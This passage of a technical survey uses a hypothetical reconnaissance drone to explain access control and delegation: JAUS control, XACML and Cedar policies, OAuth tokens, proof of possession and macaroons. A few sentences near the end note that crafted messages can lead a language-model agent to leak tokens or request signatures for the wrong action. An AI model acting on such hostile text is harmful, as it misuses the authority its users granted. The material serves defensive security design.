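| 14:12:40 | The captain's console requests control again | Accepts |

The last line is a problem if the major took control to keep D-7 away from the rescue helicopter. D-7 has no record that the major cancelled the flight. It only compares the captain's authority of 100 with the default of 50, so the captain can send it straight back over area B. With an older JAUS mechanism for continuous streams of commands, the captain would not have had to ask for control. Under *The Joint Architecture for Unmanned Systems Reference Architecture Specification* (2007), when the active commander's connection ended, the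 software automatically reactivated the suspended commander with the next highest authority.

Access Control also does not specify what D-7 does during the ten seconds without a controller. OpenJAUS's *JAUS Service Reference* lists a separate service for setting a policy on lost communications, and a drone needs such a policy.

The timeout limits how long a console can stay silent and keep control. It is separate from the expiry of the captain's order. If the captain's console keeps sending requests, it will still have control after the order expires at 14:30, even the next morning. If a hill blocks the radio for five minutes, the captain loses control at 14:10, even though the order runs until 14:30. With the timeout off, a console that has broken down stays in control until one with a higher code takes over.

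### Who checks the number?

The captain's console has code 100 because someone configured it that way. OpenJAUS's *RequestControl* (2019) shows that the code is the only data field in the request, which has no signature, name or purpose. The sender is supposed to fill in its own code, and the service's rules include no test of whether the sender is entitled to it.

The header that precedes the data in a JAUS message does not authenticate the sender either. The 2007 specification lists its twelve fields, which total 16 bytes. They hold the message's properties and type, four numbers identifying the destination, four identifying the source, the size of the data and a sequence number. Anyone who can put messages on the network can enter false source numbers. Designers can add encryption or authentication to the radio link underneath JAUS to protect against outsiders, but this does not stop a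 console already on the network from sending a higher authority code than its user is entitled to.

A false claim of 255 would be especially hard to reverse, because pre-emption requires a strictly higher code and 255 is the highest. The major could not take D-7 back through Access Control as long as the false console kept renewing its request.

A code also cannot show that a human gave the order. JAUS calls the component that issues commands a "commander", and the first part of the specification allows a human, a computer or both to perform that function. If someone queries D-7 for its controller, the reply described in OpenJAUS's *ReportControl* consists of the console's address and its code, so an investigator would have to find out separately who was at the console.

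### The captain's order in each system

KAoS can express most of what the captain is allowed to do. It can state that D-7 may photograph only in area B and may not release the payload, but it handles the 14:30 limit less well. Access Control can keep the captain from releasing the payload if the staff give the release mechanism its own control service with a default code of 150, which is higher than the captain's 100. But it has no field for area B or for 14:30, and once the captain controls the camera, the service does not restrict what the captain photographs.

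Enforcing the KAoS version requires a shared vocabulary, an onboard guard, an enforcer for each type of action and a directory to distribute changes. The policy would have no effect on an ally's drone without these parts. A JAUS console needs only a robot that understands the same messages, which has helped the standard spread. Mazzara (2016), in *Robotics & Autonomous Systems*, reports that the US Army's interoperability profile for ground robots takes its software messages primarily from JAUS. Mathiassen and co-authors describe trials in which NATO groups used the standard and the profile to connect different ground robots and consoles, and found that teams could comply with parts of the standard fairly quickly.

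Neither KAoS nor JAUS gives D-7 a signed chain of grants from the major to the captain. SPKI certificates had offered such a chain in 1999, and engineers tried it on robots in 2026. In the coalition experiment, the underlying network authenticated the agents, but the sample KAoS policy has no signature and does not name its author. JAUS moved slightly towards stating a purpose when a later version of the ground-robot profile added a request to hand over control. OpenJAUS's *RequestHandoff* (2019) shows a text field called "Explanation" next to the authority code. The captain could write "photograph the bridge until 14:30" there, and whoever had control could read it before agreeing, but D-7 cannot enforce a limit written as free text.

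## Attribute-based policies and the policy decision point, 2003 to 2026

KAoS and JAUS represented permission so differently that neither could use the other's rules. Large organisations had a similar problem with their office systems. According to *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), from the computing-standards consortium OASIS, several departments might each manage part of a company's security policy, while staff configured each enforcement point, such as the mail system or the remote-access system, separately. Changing the policy was expensive and unreliable, and hardly anyone could see the whole of it. XACML is a common language for writing such policies. OASIS issued the first version in February 2003 and the third in January 2013.

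### From roles to attributes

According to *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026), roles had already made permissions manageable in large organisations and let administrators give each person only those the job required. But a role describes the requester, and many access decisions also depend on what is requested and the circumstances.

NIST gives the example of a rule that lets all nurse practitioners in a cardiology department view the records of heart patients. The rule also covers nurses who join later and records created later, as long as they have the right attributes. Similarly, if the major's rule refers to "any drone assigned to this operation", the staff can replace D-7 with another drone, or borrow one from an ally, by changing the new drone's attributes without changing the rule.

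XACML kept roles but treats them as attributes of the requester, so a rule can include "captain" alongside a time and a place.

Products arrived before anyone agreed on what they should do. Route Fifty (2013) reported that companies had developed and deployed ABAC systems without a common set of requirements. The US government's council of chief information officers had recommended ABAC in December 2011 for sharing information between organisations, and the 2014 guide by Hu and colleagues was NIST's attempt to supply the missing definition. Its attributes fall into four classes, which XACML also uses (with "resource" for "object"):

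| Class | What it describes | In the captain's order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | Whoever is asking | D-7's identity and position, and the captain whose authority it is using |
| Resource | The thing requested | The bridge and its location |
| Action | What the subject wants to do | Photograph |
| Environment | Facts independent of the other three | The time, and whether area B is open |

D-7's request has two subjects, the drone and the captain. The OASIS standard puts subjects that act in different capacities into separate categories. A rule can then test D-7's position and the captain's authority without confusing the two subjects, which was the mistake behind the confused deputy.

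### The rest of the machinery

The photograph at 14:05 involved an enforcement point, a policy decision point (PDP) and several information points. XACML adds a policy administration point (PAP), where people write policies and make them available to the PDP. It also adds a context handler, which translates between the camera's message format and the standard one and fetches attributes when the PDP needs them. This translation lets one policy serve drones whose manufacturers use different message formats.

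Once the PDP has tested an attribute, it must use the same value for the rest of the decision. If D-7 crosses the boundary of area B during a decision, the PDP finishes with the position it first used. This prevents a decision from mixing two positions, but the answer may be slightly out of date when it reaches the camera.

### The policy for D-7

Here is the policy in pseudocode, leaving out flight. "Authority" means the officer whose verified token came with the request.

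```
POLICY for D-7, rules combined by deny-overrides

Rule 1  PERMIT if  action is photograph
               and authority is the captain
               and D-7's position is inside area B
               and the aim point is inside area B
               and time is at or after 14:00 and before 14:30

Rule 2  DENY   if  action is photograph
               and the status of area B is "closed"

Rule 3  PERMIT if  action is release payload
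               and authority is the major

Rule 4  DENY   if  action is release payload
               and authority is not the major
```

Suppose the captain's token accompanies three requests, area B is open, and both the drone and its aim point are inside it. The PDP evaluates every rule for every request:

| | Photograph at 14:05 | Photograph at 14:31 | Payload release at 14:05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
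| Rule 1 | Permit: all conditions hold | Not applicable: too late | Not applicable: different action |
| Rule 2 | Not applicable: area is open | Not applicable: area is open | Not applicable: different action |
| Rule 3 | Not applicable: different action | Not applicable: different action | Not applicable: authority is the captain's |
| Rule 4 | Not applicable: different action | Not applicable: different action | Deny: authority is not the major's |
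| Result | Permit | Not applicable | Deny |

In the middle column, nothing in the policy forbids a photograph at 14:31. Rule 1's condition is false, so the rule does not apply, but its "permit" does not become a "deny".

The camera's PEP determines what happens next. OASIS leaves the behaviour of a basic PEP undefined when the result is "not applicable". A permit-biased PEP allows everything except an explicit deny, so D-7 would take the photograph at 14:31 and the captain's time limit would have no effect. D-7 needs a deny-biased PEP, which blocks everything except an explicit permit.

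Wrapping the policy in an outer one that uses another standard method, deny-unless-permit, would fix this by turning any result other than a permit into a deny. Adding a final rule that denies everything would not help, because under deny-overrides it would also block the photograph at 14:05.

The fourth possible result, "indeterminate", means the PDP could not complete the evaluation. If the staff have marked D-7's position as required and the navigation receiver loses its signal for a few seconds, the PDP can return "indeterminate" and name the missing attribute. The PEP can then get a new position and resubmit the request. Deny-unless-permit would replace that result with a plain "deny", so a deny-biased PEP is probably the better protection for D-7's camera.

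### When two rules disagree

KAoS settled conflicts between policies by comparing priority numbers and update times. In XACML, the writer of a policy chooses a combining algorithm, a procedure for turning the results of several rules into one. Deny-overrides works as follows:

1. If any rule denies, the result is deny.
2. Otherwise, if an error stopped a rule that might have denied, the result is indeterminate.
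3. Otherwise, if any rule permits, the result is permit.
4. Otherwise, if an error stopped a rule that might have permitted, the result is indeterminate.
5. Otherwise, the result is not applicable.

Permit-overrides is the same procedure with permit and deny exchanged.

At 14:12 the major learns about the rescue helicopter and changes the status of area B to "closed". The captain's token is still valid, so rule 1 permits the next photograph while rule 2 denies it. The result depends on the algorithm, and also on whether the new status has reached D-7:

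| Status of area B in D-7's records | Deny-overrides | Permit-overrides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open | Permit | Permit |
| Closed | Deny | Permit |
| Missing, and marked as required | Indeterminate | Permit |
| Missing, and not marked as required | Permit | Permit |

In the last row, the PDP finds no value for the status, so it cannot match "closed". Rule 2 therefore does not apply, and rule 1 permits the photograph. An out-of-date status has the same effect. Attributes are optional by default, so if a policy writer forgets to mark the status as required, the policy permits photographs whenever the status is unknown.

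OASIS illustrates this danger with a policy that admits everyone except known credit risks. If the credit database is unavailable, the policy admits the credit risks too. Rewording rule 2 as "deny unless the status is open" avoids the problem because a missing status then leads to a denial. Rule 4 already has this form, so a release request with no recorded authority fails.

Deny-overrides is not always the safer choice. Suppose the closure of area B also bans flight there, and D-7 is inside when the major closes it. Under deny-overrides, the ban would override D-7's standing permission to fly home, so D-7 could not legally leave, even though it has to. The staff could put the ban and the permission in a separate policy that uses permit-overrides.

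A permit may also carry an obligation, such as encrypting the picture. XACML requires the PEP to refuse the action unless it can interpret and carry out the obligation. The standard defines no obligations itself, so D-7's policy writers and camera software developers have to agree on a vocabulary for them.

### Who may write the rules

Anyone who can edit this policy can delete rule 4 and add the captain to rule 3. The PDP would then return "permit" for a payload release on the captain's authority, and the PEP would pass the command to the release mechanism. *Delegation, Policy Administration, and Trust in XACML*, an October 2003 message from an OASIS committee member, noted that the PDP relied on whichever authorities its administrators had configured it to trust.

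OASIS's *XACML v3.0 Administration and Delegation Profile Version 1.0* (2014) supplements access policies, which govern what somebody may do, with administrative policies, which govern who may issue policies and about which situations. With both kinds, a system can let the captain permit photographs without letting D-7 permit another drone to take them.

Each policy may identify its issuer. If it has no issuer, the PDP trusts it without further checks. The major's operation might use four policies, in which the captain has again asked for too much:

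```
Policy A  trusted, installed by the staff before take-off
          The major may issue policies about D-7's camera and payload.

Policy B  issued by the major
          The captain may issue policies about D-7 photographing
          inside area B from 14:00 to 14:30.

Policy C  issued by the captain
          D-7 may photograph inside area B and release its payload
          until 14:50.

Policy D  issued by a lieutenant
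          D-7 may photograph inside area B until 14:30.
```

When D-7 requests to photograph the bridge at 14:05, policies C and D both permit it. The PDP then checks whether each issuer had the right to do so, a process called reduction. For policy C, it finds that policy B allows the captain to issue a policy permitting this photograph, and then that policy A allows the major to give the captain that right. Policy A is trusted, so the search stops and policy C's permit counts. No policy gives the lieutenant any such right, so the PDP discards policy D.

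At 14:40, policy C still permits photography, but policy B no longer supports it. Policy C also permits a payload release, which policy B never supports. The captain's policy is therefore valid for only some requests, and nobody has to correct it. SPKI had to compute the overlap between two grants, which is hard for shapes on a map, but XACML only has to check whether a single point lies inside both areas.

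Prohibitions need authority too. If the lieutenant issued a policy closing area B, the PDP would discard it unless a chain of policies authorised the lieutenant to issue denials. The PDP also discards unauthorised policies that produce errors. Otherwise, someone with no authority could stop the camera by writing a broken policy that made every result indeterminate.

The profile limits the number of links in a chain, an idea SPKI's designers had considered and rejected. OASIS concedes that nobody can strictly enforce such a limit, but considers it useful for stating the policy.

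An earlier draft would have let the major control the chain more closely, such as by requiring that anyone to whom the captain passed the right to grant access to photographs also be an officer. The OASIS committee dropped this control because, as a member explained on its mailing list, the PDP might have had to examine every possible ordering of the administrative policies. The number of orderings grows roughly as n factorial, so ten policies have about 3.6 million. In the simplified design, the major can control who receives the right to grant access from the major, but not who receives it from the captain.

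Military users would also have to decide what happens when an officer changes post. If the major relieves the captain at 14:10, a PDP that uses current attributes stops applying policies that depended on the captain's post, while one that uses historic attributes continues to apply them because the captain held the post when issuing them. OASIS permits either approach but forbids mixing them. Using current attributes seems safer for D-7, at least while the staff can send it updates. Using historic attributes requires reliable evidence of when each officer issued each policy.

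A simpler way to delegate is to hand over an attribute, such as a role. *Adding Support to XACML for Multi-Domain User to User Dynamic Delegation* distinguishes passing a role to another user from passing on the right to decide what the role permits. The captain could make a lieutenant "acting captain" for half an hour, and every rule about captains would apply to the lieutenant. This is convenient when the role has few powers but risky when other staff keep adding more powers to it.

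### Permission that continues during use

Filming can continue after permission expires, whereas a photograph takes only a fraction of a second. If permission is checked only when D-7 starts filming at 14:28, it could record for ten minutes, even if permission expires before 14:38.

The researchers Jaehong Park and Ravi Sandhu developed usage control to deal with this. As Wei and Xiong describe it, authorisation becomes a property of the whole period of use, and the model adds three things to ordinary attribute rules. For D-7's video, they could work like this:

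- **Continuity:** the PDP checks the conditions again while D-7 is filming, and stops the camera at 14:30 or when the drone leaves area B.
- **Mutability:** using a permission changes the attributes. If D-7 may record for five minutes in total, each minute of filming reduces what remains.
- **Obligations:** D-7 must report its position every minute while it films, and loses the permission if it misses a report.

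Continuity depends on how often the system checks. If D-7 flies at 20 metres per second and the PDP checks its position once a second, it can film up to 20 metres beyond the boundary before the camera stops. More frequent checks shorten that distance but use more of the onboard computer's time.

Usage control helps only with actions that somebody can interrupt. Once the payload has left the aircraft, withdrawing permission has no effect, so all protection must come from the check before release. Similarly, software can delete an unauthorised video from D-7, but not the copies D-7 has already transmitted.

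### Cedar and Open Policy Agent

Newer policy languages are much easier to write than XACML. Cedar, which Amazon released as open source in 2023, can express rule 1 in a few lines:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"D-7",
  action == Action::"photograph",
  resource
) when {
  context.authority == "captain" &&
  context.position_area == "B" &&
  resource.area == "B" &&
  context.minute >= 840 && context.minute < 870
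};
```

The numbers 840 and 870 are 14:00 and 14:30 in minutes since midnight. Cedar cannot compare shapes on a map, so other software would have to convert D-7's coordinates into the name of an area first.

Cedar always combines rules the same way. A matching "forbid" overrides any "permit", and a request that matches no rule is denied. This removes the choice of algorithm, but missing attributes can still cause trouble. If a rule refers to a missing attribute, Cedar records an error and skips the rule. If rule 2 were written without a check that the status of area B exists, Cedar would skip it when the status was missing, and the photograph would go ahead. Cedar's validator checks policies against a description of the attributes they may use. If that description marks the status as optional, the validator rejects a rule that uses it without first checking that it exists.

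Cedar's designers left out loops and some other features so that software could translate a policy into a logical formula. A solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, can then compare two policies over every possible request. If a staff officer editing the policy typed `<= 870` instead of `< 870`, tests at 14:05 and 14:31 would give the same answers as before, but the solver would find a request at exactly 14:30 that only the new version permits. It could also prove that no combination of attributes lets D-7 release its payload on the captain's authority. It cannot establish that the reported position is true or that the major meant area B.

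Open Policy Agent (OPA) is a more general engine. Its language, Rego, works with almost any structured data, and its policies can return answers other than yes or no, such as a list of the areas that D-7 may photograph. This generality makes it harder to prove how a policy will treat every possible request, so teams that use OPA usually test their policies on examples.

Evaluating a policy is fast in either language. Cedar's designers reported in 2024 that Cedar made decisions in microseconds, tens of times faster than Rego, on policies for applications such as document sharing. They tested their own product on ordinary computers, so the ratio may not hold on a drone. The difference probably matters little for D-7, because waiting for a fresh position or an answer from headquarters would take far longer than evaluating four rules.

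### A common interface

Several policy engines are available, and an enforcement point built for one often cannot communicate with a decision point built for another. Curity's *OpenID Authorization Exchange (AuthZEN)* gives the example of an enforcement point designed for OPA, which will not work with a XACML decision point. An army that bought its drones and its policy software from different companies could easily have this problem.

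AuthZEN, a working group of the OpenID Foundation, has standardised the messages between the policy enforcement point (PEP) and the policy decision point (PDP). The PEP sends a subject, an action, a resource and context, and the PDP replies with a decision of true or false. XACML allows four results instead of two. Having only two suits a deny-biased PEP, but any explanation of what went wrong has to go in optional data in the reply. A camera that supports AuthZEN could switch from one policy engine to another, but the staff would still have to rewrite the policy because AuthZEN does not standardise the policy language.

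OpenID Foundation's *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved* (2026) announced in January that members had adopted the interface by 81 votes to one, with 25 abstentions. In June, the Foundation (2026) announced a draft for actions that a policy cannot authorise until somebody meets a prerequisite, such as an approval. If the captain asked for a payload release, a system built on this draft could refer the request to the major instead of refusing it. Gazitt's *AuthZEN Profile for OAuth 2.0 Token Issuance* (2026) proposes asking a PDP whether to issue a token. The PDP could then block a token for a release on the captain's authority.

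The International Telecommunication Union published *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) 3.1* in April 2024. OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0*, from February 2026, is a draft successor that keeps XACML's model but drops the requirement to write policies in XML, a verbose text format. It also merges policies and sets of policies into one kind of object.

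Researchers disagree about how well attribute-based access control suits language-model agents. Wei and Xiong object that such agents choose their own requests. Tallam argues in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) that attribute rules do not fully cover delegation between agents.

### The cost of many attributes

The main drawback of ABAC is that large policies are hard to read and review. The first example in the XACML standard takes 39 lines to state that anyone with an email address at a certain company may do anything to any resource. Cedar policies are far shorter, but shorter syntax does not reduce the number of attribute combinations a policy has to handle. Ten true-or-false attributes produce 1,024 combinations, and twenty produce over a million.

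An access list shows directly who may use the camera. With an attribute-based policy, a reviewer who wants to find out what D-7 may do at 14:20 has to know its position and aim point, the status of area B and which officer's token it holds, and then work through every rule and combining algorithm. The policy for D-7 has only four rules, but one of them permitted a photograph when an attribute was missing.

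A correct rule can also become wrong when the organisation changes. OASIS describes an engineering department that lets everyone except secretaries change the source code. The department merges with another whose secretaries have the title "administrative assistant", and the administrative assistants gain access to the code without anyone editing the rule. The major could have the same problem if an ally joined the operation and used a different word from "closed" for an area that its aircraft must avoid.

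A solver can check a property of the policy, such as whether the captain can ever release the payload, but somebody has to realise that it needs checking. For D-7, the major could reasonably approve a short list of such properties and a few worked requests, and leave the full policy text to specialists, but would then be accountable for a document that only the specialists had read.

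## Short-lived signed tokens, 2012 to 2026

Rule 1 of D-7's policy applies only if "authority is the captain". The onboard PDP can read a clock and a navigation receiver, but it cannot directly detect the captain's approval. D-7 must therefore include an authority token with each request as evidence of that approval.

Most software now gets its tokens through OAuth 2.0, a framework from 2012 that lets one program use a person's account on another service without learning the password. Zagidulin and Caballero (2026), in *Delegated Authority Evaluations*, a draft report from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, find that almost all production systems use it. Applied to D-7, it would work like this:

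1. The mission software asks an authorisation server at headquarters for permission to photograph area B.
2. The captain logs in to that server and approves the request.
3. The server checks that the major has given the captain this power, and signs a token.
4. The mission software sends the token to the camera with each request.

For the photograph at 14:05, the captain signed the order personally and the PDP followed the chain back to the major. Here the server checks the chain once, before take-off, and signs the token with its own key, so the camera's verifier needs one public key instead of one for every officer. But anyone who takes over the server can issue tokens in any captain's name.

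### The fields of D-7's token

OAuth 2.0 does not prescribe a format for tokens. A common choice is the one that Jones (2015), in *JSON Web Token (JWT)*, specifies, in which a token is a short list of named fields followed by a signature. The standard reserves names for the fields that nearly everybody needs:

| Field | Name in the token | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Issuer | iss | Headquarters authorisation server |
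| Authorising commander | sub | The captain |
| Agent | act | D-7 |
| Recipient | aud | D-7's camera |
| Action | scope | Photograph |
| Area | Chosen by the staff | B |
| Start | nbf ("not before") | 14:00 |
| Expiry | exp | 14:30 |
| Unique number | jti | 4711 |
| Policy version | Chosen by the staff | 12 |
| Signature | Follows the fields | Computed from everything above |

The names "act" and "scope" come from a later standard for exchanging tokens. Area and policy version have no reserved names, so the staff and the camera's developers must agree on names in advance, as they had to with XACML obligations.

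Auth0's *Class RegisteredClaims*, the documentation of a widely used software library, restates the rule that a verifier must refuse a token on or after its expiry time. A request at exactly 14:30 therefore fails, which agrees with rule 1.

### Checking the token

D-7's verifier, which can be part of the PDP, goes through these checks and refuses the request if any of them fails:

1. The signature method is one that the staff have approved. Otherwise a forger could send an unsigned token that gives its method as "none".
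2. The issuer is on the verifier's own list, and the verifier takes the public key from that list. If it took the key from the token, anyone could sign with a key of their own.
3. The signature matches the text. This catches any alteration.
4. The recipient is this camera. Otherwise someone could reuse a token meant for another device.
5. The time is at or after the start and before the expiry, which rules out early and late use.
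6. The request comes from D-7, which has to prove it with its own key. This blocks a thief who has copied the token.
7. The action is on the token, and the drone and the bridge are both inside area B. This keeps D-7 from using a genuine token for something else.
8. The unique number is not on the list of cancelled tokens. This enforces a withdrawal, provided that the list is up to date.
9. The policy version is still in force, so that a token issued under replaced rules does not outlive them.

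The verifier must complete the first three checks before relying on any other field, because until then the whole text might be forged. After the ninth check, the PDP still has to evaluate the current policy, including whether area B is open.

### What a valid signature leaves open

Suppose the captain's screen at 13:55 shows "D-7, area B, 30 minutes" but not the token's action field, which contains "photograph, transmit to allied network". The captain is busy and presses "approve". The token passes every check, and D-7 sends its pictures to an ally the captain did not have in mind.

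The signature does not show that the captain understood the request, or even that the captain was the person at the keyboard. Displaying every field in plain language before approval would make the request easier to understand, but the captain could still approve it without reading it.

A signature also does little to control what the agent does within its limits. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that a credential can verify what an agent is but cannot guarantee what it will do, since the same model can produce different outputs from the same input. The captain wanted a picture of the bridge, but if area B also contains a clinic, a token for "photograph, area B" permits the agent to photograph the clinic too.

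### Acting for the captain or as the captain

The token above names both the captain and D-7. It would be simpler to give the drone the captain's own token. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a January 2020 standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, calls this impersonation, because whoever receives the token cannot tell the drone from the captain. With delegation, D-7 keeps its own identity, and the token records that the drone is acting for the captain.

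Impersonation is common. Otsuka and colleagues cite industry figures in which only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as principals in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. If D-7 used the captain's token, the log would record that the captain took every photograph, and the staff could not revoke the drone's access without also revoking the captain's.

To get a delegation token, D-7's mission software sends the authorisation server two existing tokens: a subject token, which identifies the captain, and an actor token, which identifies D-7. The server checks both and may return a new token with the captain under "sub" and D-7 under "act". Without an actor token, the request can result only in impersonation.

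Now suppose that D-7's lens fogs up and it passes the job to D-8. After a second exchange, the relevant part of the token looks like this:

```
"sub": "captain",
"act": {
  "sub": "D-8",
  "act": { "sub": "D-7" }
}
```

The outer "act" contains the current actor, D-8, and the inner one the previous actor, D-7. The inner entries are for information only, and the standard forbids verifiers to use them in access decisions, even though the nesting resembles a delegation chain. If the major has ruled that D-7 may not pass on its jobs, D-8's camera cannot enforce the rule from this token, so the server would have to refuse the exchange. To help the server decide, the captain's token can include a "may_act" field, which lists who may act for the captain.

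The standard by Jones and colleagues allows the new token to be narrower than the old one but does not require it. Cancelling the captain's original token does not automatically cancel D-8's. Attenuation and revocation therefore depend on how carefully somebody has configured the server, whereas SPKI's rule for combining certificates narrowed authority automatically.

The record of earlier actors can also be false. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026), a post on a pseudonymous security blog, describes an attack disclosed to the OAuth working group in February 2026. A compromised program submits a subject token from one delegation and an actor token from another, and the server signs a token for a chain of events that never happened. In the major's operation, the token might record the captain as acting through a drone the captain never used. A server that enforced "may_act"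 should catch that simple case. For longer chains, *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for preserving and validating the path from one exchange to the next. The June draft has six variants, which differ in how much of the chain they disclose and whether a verifier can check it cryptographically.

### Making a stolen token useless

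An ordinary OAuth token is a bearer token, meaning anyone who holds it can use it. Zagidulin and Caballero consider bearer tokens dangerous in any system of agents, because tokens end up in log files and in the text a language model processes, where a cleverly worded message may get the model to reveal them.

The remedy is to tie the token to a key that never leaves D-7. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, specify a way to do this for web requests, and the same steps would work for a camera:

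1. D-7 generates a pair of keys and keeps the private one in a chip that will not export it.
2. The authorisation server puts a hash of the public key into the token. A hash is a short fingerprint that is practically impossible to match with different data.
3. For each photograph, the chip signs a small proof containing the type of request, the camera's network address, the time, a fresh unique number and a hash of the token.
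4. The camera's verifier checks the signature on the proof, and checks that the key and the token match the two hashes. It also checks that the proof is recent and that nobody has used its number before.

A thief who copies the token cannot sign a proof. A thief who also copies one of D-7's proofs can send only the same type of request to the same address, and only until the proof expires or the verifier recognises its number. A proof without a token grants nothing, since it shows only possession of a key.

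The standard's proofs cover the address and type of a request but not its contents. Fett and colleagues rely on the encrypted connection to protect the contents. This matters for D-7 because, if the aim point travels in the message body, someone who can alter messages inside that connection could move the camera from the bridge to the village without invalidating the proof. The standard allows extra fields in a proof, and the aim point should be one of them.

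Hostile code on board is a harder problem. It cannot extract the key from the chip, but it can request signatures from it. It could collect proofs dated 14:20 in advance and send them to another machine along with the token. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who prepares proofs at work and uses them elsewhere, beyond the bank's audit controls. A verifier can prevent this by requiring each proof to include an unpredictable value it has just supplied. D-7's camera could do this without a radio link, since the camera and the chip are on the same aircraft.

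Adoption of tokens tied to keys is slow. Official guidance from January 2025 recommends them but does not require them. The draft of OAuth 2.1, now in its seventh year, doesn't require them either. Zagidulin and Caballero report that most OAuth deployments still issue plain bearer tokens.

### Narrowing a token without the server

At 13:58 the captain decides that D-7 should stay in the northern half of area B, but the link to headquarters is down. With token exchange, the captain would have to wait for the server. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token that its holder can restrict without contacting the server.

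Macaroons use a message authentication code (usually HMAC), a short code computed from a message and a secret key. The same key creates and checks the code, so there is no public key.

Suppose headquarters and D-7's PDP share a secret key, K. Headquarters starts with the token's number and then adds restrictions, called caveats, one at a time. Each code becomes the key for the next:

```
C0 = HMAC(K,  "token 4711")
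C1 = HMAC(C0, "agent is D-7")
C2 = HMAC(C1, "action is photograph")
C3 = HMAC(C2, "drone and aim point are in area B")
C4 = HMAC(C3, "time is 14:00 or later, and before 14:30")
```

The captain receives the five lines of text and C4, but not K or the earlier codes. To narrow the area, the captain's tablet performs one more step:

```
C5 = HMAC(C4, "drone and aim point are in the northern half of area B")
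```

The captain sends D-7 the six lines of text and C5, but withholds C4. When D-7 requests a photograph, the PDP recomputes all six codes, starting from K, and compares the last one with C5. It then checks that the request satisfies every caveat.

D-7's mission software might try to get the southern half back:

| Attempt | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Delete the last caveat | It needs C4 to go with the shorter text. Finding C4 from C5 would mean running HMAC backwards, which nobody knows how to do |
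| Change "northern half" to "southern half" | The PDP computes a different final code and refuses |
| Delete the time limit from the middle | Every later code changes, and the PDP refuses |
| Add "drone and aim point are anywhere" | The code is valid, but the northern caveat still applies |

So a holder can add restrictions but not remove them. This depends on the captain keeping C4 private, because anyone who obtains it has all of area B again. Macaroons also avoid SPKI's difficulty with overlapping shapes in the same way XACML does.

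A caveat can also require confirmation from a third party. Suppose the captain wants an airspace office to confirm that area B is clear. The captain's tablet picks a new secret, R, and adds a caveat containing two encrypted copies of it. One copy, together with the question "is area B clear?", is for the office. The other is encrypted with C5, so D-7's PDP can read it after recomputing C5. If the answer is yes, the office uses R to start a second macaroon, perhaps valid for only a minute, and D-7 presents both macaroons. After the major's cancellation at 14:12, the office would stop issuing confirmations and D-7's photography would end within a minute. However, D-7 would have to reach the office every minute, so it could no longer work without a link.

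Macaroons take little computation to make. On a 2.33 GHz server, Birgisson and colleagues measured 2.8 microseconds for one HMAC, against 458 for a signature with RSA, a widely used public-key method, and 54,000 for generating an RSA key pair. The gap is smaller for verification, which took 27 microseconds for an RSA signature and would take about 17 for the captain's chain of six HMACs. Speed matters for a website that issues millions of tokens, but hardly for a drone that narrows one token before a flight.

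The main weakness is that checking a macaroon requires K, and anyone who holds K can also forge one. An enemy who captures D-7 and extracts K could forge macaroons for every device that shares it, so each drone needs its own key. A macaroon is also poor evidence of who made it, because either headquarters or D-7 could have produced it. Birgisson and colleagues concede that the only real advantages of macaroons over SPKI and similar systems are efficiency and ease of adoption. Madden (2024), in slides on using macaroons with OAuth, lists the lack of a formal standard first among the reasons to avoid them.

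### Permission in the token or at headquarters

The captain's JSON token and the macaroon both contain the permission itself. Other tokens contain much less. Some are just random numbers, and the verifier has to ask headquarters what they authorise. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) standardised this procedure. Others identify only the captain and D-7, and a PDP works out from the policy what they are allowed to do.

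| Design | Can D-7 photograph while the link is down? | What it gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token carries the permission | Yes, with stored keys and a working clock | A cancellation may not take effect before expiry |
| Random number, looked up at headquarters | No | Every photograph depends on the link |
| Token identifies the parties, PDP at headquarters | No | The same, though new rules apply at once |
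| Token identifies the parties, PDP on board | Yes | D-7 may be applying old rules |

D-7 therefore needs one of the designs that work on board. None of these designs handles the major's cancellation at 14:12. Zagidulin and Caballero compared seven groups of specifications and found that none defines how revocation should work when the network splits.

They also object to tokens that only identify the parties, because such a token doesn't limit its holder to one task. Suppose the policy also lets the captain send D-7 over area C on another mission. If a misleading message causes D-7's software to try to photograph area C, a token reading "the captain, through D-7" would support that request as well as the intended one, which is another case of the confused deputy. A token for "photograph, area B" would not support the request for area C.

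Leaving the decision to a PDP, though, lets the major change one rule without anybody reissuing tokens, and base decisions on facts that nobody knew when the token was signed. D-7 can get the benefits of both tokens and a PDP if its onboard PDP treats the token as an upper limit and refuses anything that the current policy does not also permit. The staff must then keep two sets of restrictions consistent, and the drone may refuse a valid order because of a forgotten rule.

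### Identity-bound capability tokens

Several proposals from 2026 try to combine the macaroon's offline narrowing with signatures that anyone can check. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) gives the example of a user who signs a token allowing a coordinating agent to plan a trip from Los Angeles to Paris for up to $5,000. The coordinator then signs a narrower token that lets a flight agent reserve seats for up to $1,500. The airline's software checks both signatures and confirms that the second token grants no more than the first. It can also send the flight agent a random string to sign, to prove that it is the agent the token was issued to.

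For D-7, this would restore the chain from the major to the captain to the drone, with a signature at each link. The earlier links would count in the access decision, unlike the inner entries in token exchange. Any ally with the right public keys could check the token without being able to forge it, whereas anyone who can check a macaroon can also forge one. The captain could also narrow the token's permissions without contacting a server. SPKI offered most of this in 1999, but it used bare keys rather than identities that a verifier can look up, and it was not designed for agents that cannot keep secrets.

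That design puts the keys in a wallet, a separate program that signs on the agent's behalf. A language-model agent can request a signature but never sees the private key, so a hostile message cannot make the agent reveal it. Such a message can still lead the agent to request a signature for the wrong action. If the wallet holds a token for all of area B, a misled D-7 can obtain a valid signature for a photograph of the clinic. Subramanian and Sengupta list further risks, such as an agent that discloses too much through many small requests, and suggest limiting the rate of requests and asking the user to approve each disclosure.

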